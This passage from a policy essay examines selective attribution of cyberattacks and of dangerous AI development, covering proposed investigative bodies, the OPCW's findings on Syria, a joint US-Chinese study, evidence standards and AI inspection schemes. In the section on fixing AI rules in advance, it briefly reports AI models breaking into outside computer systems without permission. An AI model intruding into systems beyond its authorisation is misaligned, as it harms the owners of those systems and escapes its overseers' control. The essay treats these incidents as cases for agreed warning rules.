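Davis and colleagues exclude governments from their proposed consortium partly because a member government would steer it away from cases that might expose that government's own operations. They suggest drawing members from companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft in the United States, Kaspersky in Russia and Huawei in China. A small team would examine the evidence while other members looked for mistakes. The consortium would let the parties respond before it published, and would not recommend punishment.

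The consortium's rules for choosing cases matter most for selectivity. Davis and colleagues model them on the US Supreme Court's practice, in which four of the nine justices can accept a case. In a consortium of 30 members, the same proportion would let 14 open an investigation, so a majority friendly to the suspect could not block it.

Only a victim could ask the consortium for an investigation. Iran could have asked for one after Stuxnet, if it had been willing to let experts from American companies examine a nuclear plant's computers. Belgacom could have asked too, but the Belgian state owns about half the company and never formally accused Britain. The consortium would therefore help victims that want to name a Western government, but do little when a victim prefers to protect an ally.

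Secret intelligence could also skew the consortium's findings. The consortium would have to admit when it could not solve a case without government help, and governments could volunteer information, presumably more readily against rivals than against friends. Member companies might still fear losing business, as Palo Alto Networks reportedly did when it removed China from a report. A joint finding would spread that risk, although China has shown that it can ban many foreign companies' software at once.

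Shany and Schmitt developed their argument in workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts. They expect an international body to appeal mainly to three groups: states that cannot investigate well themselves, states that want others to join their accusations, and organisations that impose sanctions. Albania and Montenegro, for example, both relied on larger NATO members after the attacks of 2022. An independent investigator would reduce that dependence, which would remove one reason not to accuse a powerful ally.

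The European Union could use such a body to check proposed names before imposing sanctions. Its cyber sanctions rules set no minimum level of evidence for a member state to propose a name, and they do not require that state to share the underlying intelligence with the other members.

States with strong cyber capabilities showed little interest in an international body because they can already investigate, retaliate and gather allies without one. Some also believe that clearer law would restrain only the governments that obey it. These states hold the most intelligence, but their lack of interest makes them the least likely to contribute it.

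Workshop participants also objected to earlier plans. They feared that the council of states the Atlantic Council proposed in 2014 would become politicised, and they thought RAND's consortium would give governments too little influence. Some distrusted Microsoft's motives for its 2016 proposal. Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation did set up the CyberPeace Institute in 2019, but Shany and Schmitt describe it as mainly a source of information that helps others attribute attacks.

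Egloff thinks universities could earn more trust than companies or intelligence agencies because they publish their methods and review each other's work. If national politics influenced one university's findings, others abroad could correct them. Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto already does some of this work.

Universities would still depend on governments and companies for much of their data. Political pressure would probably also make it harder for a university in Beijing or Moscow to expose its own government than for one in Toronto, so the network might correct Western omissions better than Chinese or Russian ones.

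### How inspectors named Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has already named a state as responsible for chemical attacks. Its Investigation and Identification Team works out who carried out attacks in Syria.

Its predecessor, a joint inquiry with the United Nations, blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, called the inquiry a tool against Damascus and vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. Russia also opposed the new team, but other OPCW members outvoted it (New Lines Magazine, *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*). The vote was in June 2018, and the team started work a year later, according to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026).

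In its first report, the team blamed Syria's air force for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017 (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*). It then spent about two years investigating the April 2018 attack on Douma. The team's coordinator said there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders onto residential buildings, and left punishment to the OPCW's political bodies and the courts (OPCW, 2023). According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, the team had attributed six attacks to President Bashar al-Assad's forces by January 2026.

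Assad's government repeatedly refused to cooperate. Moscow and Damascus both rejected the OPCW team's first report (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*). When the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, Syria's foreign ministry called the conclusions "unfounded and fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*).

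The OPCW resumed fact-finding inside Syria in November 2025, after Assad fell, according to its progress report (OPCW (2026)). Syria, under its new government, then cooperated with the OPCW's identification team for the first time, as Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reported. In the resulting report, the team held the Assad government's air force responsible for a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita that injured 35 named people (EEAS's *Syria* (2026)).

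*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors have since found a large cache of undeclared chemical weapons. Assad's government had always insisted that it had handed over all such weapons. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The cache shows that Assad's government was hiding weapons while it accused the investigators of fabrication. It does not prove who carried out any particular attack, and the new government has its own reasons to help blame the old one.

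The team named a state despite that state's refusal to cooperate and a great power's opposition. It is a weaker model for ending selectivity, because its mandate covers only Syria. Most of the governments that voted for it had little reason to fear it would expose a close ally. A cyber body that investigated only North Korean thefts could likewise treat every case fairly and still produce a one-sided record.

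The chemical inspectors also had a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright. Davis and colleagues note that the United States has said it would not support a similar treaty for cyber capabilities.

### What American and Chinese researchers agreed on

Some researchers have looked for rules that both the main accuser and the main accused could accept. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It contains six essays by individual authors and seven shared recommendations, which the participants broadly accepted without negotiating every word.

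The researchers want an accuser to say which standard the accused has broken, whether international law, an agreed norm, a bilateral promise or simply the accuser's own interests. They also suggest that American officials stop harshly criticising China for the kinds of espionage that the United States itself conducts. Officials could still protest against such spying without calling it immoral.

This would deal directly with the habit of exempting oneself, much as the 2015 agreement on commercial theft did.

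Another recommendation is for the accuser to complain privately first. The suspected state would investigate, then report what it had found and what it had done to prevent it from happening again. If it showed no good will within an agreed time, the accuser could go public. In one of the essays, Scott Collard compares this with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, made after American and Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed and collided with each other. The agreement required advance notice of dangerous activities, set up a communication channel through naval attachés and arranged annual meetings.

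The other recommendations are for both countries to get better at tracing attacks, define how to conduct cyber operations responsibly, and work together against ransomware. They also include giving more thought to what should happen to a state that retaliates over an allegation it has not substantiated.

The two sides still disagreed about evidence. Chinese participants said the United States rarely publishes enough to prove its accusations. American participants replied that China's government controls its networks well enough to know whether the accusations are true, and that no country gives up its best intelligence sources. They also disagreed about what to promise. China wants a binding agreement that neither country will attack the other's networks, while Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese authors, writes that Washington regards cyber operations as a right it will never renounce.

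Lu also proposed a UN attribution body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The joint recommendations do not include one, and stress that such a body would be hard to create when states refuse to reveal their sources. They concede that Washington is unlikely to give up public accusations unless it has credible assurances that China will act on private ones.

Private notice would make governments treat rivals more like allies when they have a complaint. Belgium said little publicly about Britain, and under this plan China would also get a chance to settle a complaint quietly. The accuser would be more even-handed, but the public might learn less about both countries. The plan would not require a government to publicly accuse an ally that ignored a private complaint.

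### Standards of evidence

Fan Yang, another of the study's Chinese authors, would hold public accusations to roughly the "clear and convincing" standard, which falls between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It requires a claim to be substantially more likely true than false. Fan wants accusers to publish at least enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. More serious charges would need more support.

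*Cracking Attribution* (Lefebvre, 2018) considers whether customary international law could set a standard that victims would have to meet before retaliating. The think tank ORF America wants governments to provide clear evidence and justification whenever they attribute an operation.

A stricter standard would make the published accusations more believable. Suppose it lowered the even-handed government's chance of accusing the guilty in the earlier worked example from 80% to 60%, and its chance of accusing the innocent from 10% to 2%. An accusation would then raise an observer's belief in guilt from 30% to 93%, instead of to 77%. But the stricter standard would not make silence about an exempted ally any more informative.

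A high standard of evidence could give governments an excuse to stay silent. A government that wanted to protect an ally could always say its evidence fell short, and outsiders could not check.

To prevent selective accusations, a government would have to account for the cases it did not announce as well as those it did. It could give a parliamentary committee a confidential list of every operation that met its standard for public attribution, with the suspected state and the reason for any decision not to accuse it publicly. The committee could then publish how many of the withheld cases involved allies and how many involved rivals, without revealing sources. The government might still have motives to protect an ally, but people outside the executive could see whether it habitually did so.

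### Fixing the rules for AI in advance

Publishing evidence could also improve accusations about AI. Requiring dated evidence for each allegation would probably have revealed the conflicting dates in the American advisory's charges against DeepSeek. But the lack of an agreed definition of dangerous development is a bigger problem, because officials can decide what counts as dangerous after they know whose project it is.

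Governments could agree to issue a public warning whenever a model enters outside computer systems without permission. This rule would have covered OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed. A Chinese negotiator would probably like it, while an American might prefer a rule against publishing the weights of any model that can carry out a complete cyberattack, which would cover Zhipu's. Each country already knows which rules would embarrass the other, so a fair agreement would probably need both kinds. Governments could test a draft against past incidents to see whether it covered only one side's.

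Requiring the same incident reports from domestic and foreign developers would reduce the need for accusations. A government can order its own companies to report serious incidents but has less power over foreign ones. It could, however, make the same reports a condition of selling in its market or buying its advanced chips. This would be especially useful for an allied state's secretive project, where the United States could conceal the most by staying silent. The reports would have to go to several governments or to the public, because the US government could withhold any report that only it received.

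The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a small step in this direction. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if every signatory reports faithfully, the alerts will cover only some American developers and neither of the two governments most likely to accuse each other.

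Outside evaluation would take some judgements away from the accuser. An evaluator could run the same published tests on American, Chinese and allied models and publish all the results together. That would make it harder for a minister to cite a weakness as a reason to avoid foreign models when domestic models have the same weakness. But tests of a finished model reveal little about how its developer behaved during training. Evaluators need internal records to assess that, and companies can limit what evaluators publish from those records, as Anthropic did with METR.

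Washington and Beijing now have at least the beginnings of a way to raise concerns privately. The incident channel the United States announced in September 2026 could let one government warn the other about a dangerous project without a public quarrel. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

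The channel would be more useful if Washington and Beijing also agreed which incidents to report and how quickly to reply, just as the 1972 naval agreement set terms for notice and regular meetings. The channel could reduce the fear of retaliation that leads governments to avoid accusing a rival. It would not help with an incident in an allied country that neither government wanted to discuss.

### Who would inspect AI projects

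On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The Syrian inquiries suggest that the overseer should not depend on the Security Council for its mandate. Russia used its veto to end an inquiry into an ally, and the United States and China could use theirs to protect their own developers. A body whose members decided by majority vote would avoid the veto, but the two countries could refuse to join it or to admit its inspectors.

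Inspectors would also need a way to choose which sites to visit. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by how much cooperation they require. A state can use satellite images and other intelligence without the suspect's consent. Inspecting data centres requires access, and some other methods would rely on equipment built into the chips.

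If inspectors rely on national intelligence, their choice of sites will reflect its selectivity. The United States might send them detailed tips about Chinese data centres and none about its allies' data centres. The inspectors could treat every tip fairly and still visit mostly Chinese sites.

Random selection would avoid this. Suppose 20 large data centres fall under an agreement and inspectors visit five each year, chosen by lot. Each site then has a 25% chance of a visit in any year and a 58% chance of at least one visit in three years, regardless of its government's alliances. Tips could trigger additional visits. But inspectors can choose only from sites they know about, so they would still need intelligence to find a secret one, and states could still withhold what they know about an ally's secret site.

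### The case for treating allies differently

Some of the silence about allies may be worth keeping. A government that publicly accuses an intelligence partner may receive less information from it and so be able to trace fewer attacks by rivals.

The earlier illustration of restraint gives a rough idea of how large that loss would have to be. In that illustration, naming only rivals prevented 20 operations, and naming everyone prevented 28 if allies were four times as responsive as rivals. Naming allies would therefore be worth it unless the lost intelligence cut the number of prevented rival operations from 20 to below 12, a fall of more than 40%. If allies were no more responsive than rivals, a fall of just over 10% would make naming them a mistake. Nobody has published figures showing which case is closer to reality.

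Defenders of discretion also argue that private pressure works better on allies, because they can change course without humiliation. This is plausible, but the evidence that governments listen to friends mostly concerns public criticism, such as the UN's human rights reviews and Angela Merkel's complaint about American spying. Successful private pressure rarely leaves a record, so outsiders cannot tell how often it works or whether a government that claims to be using it has done anything.

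A government could keep the benefits of private pressure by giving allies and rivals the same deadline to stop an operation and repair the damage if they want to avoid a public accusation. Google's Project Zero does something similar with software makers, usually giving them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An oversight committee would need to know when each countdown began, or the government could quietly extend the deadline for an ally. For a dangerous AI project, the deadline might have to be days instead of months, because a training run could finish before a longer deadline expired.
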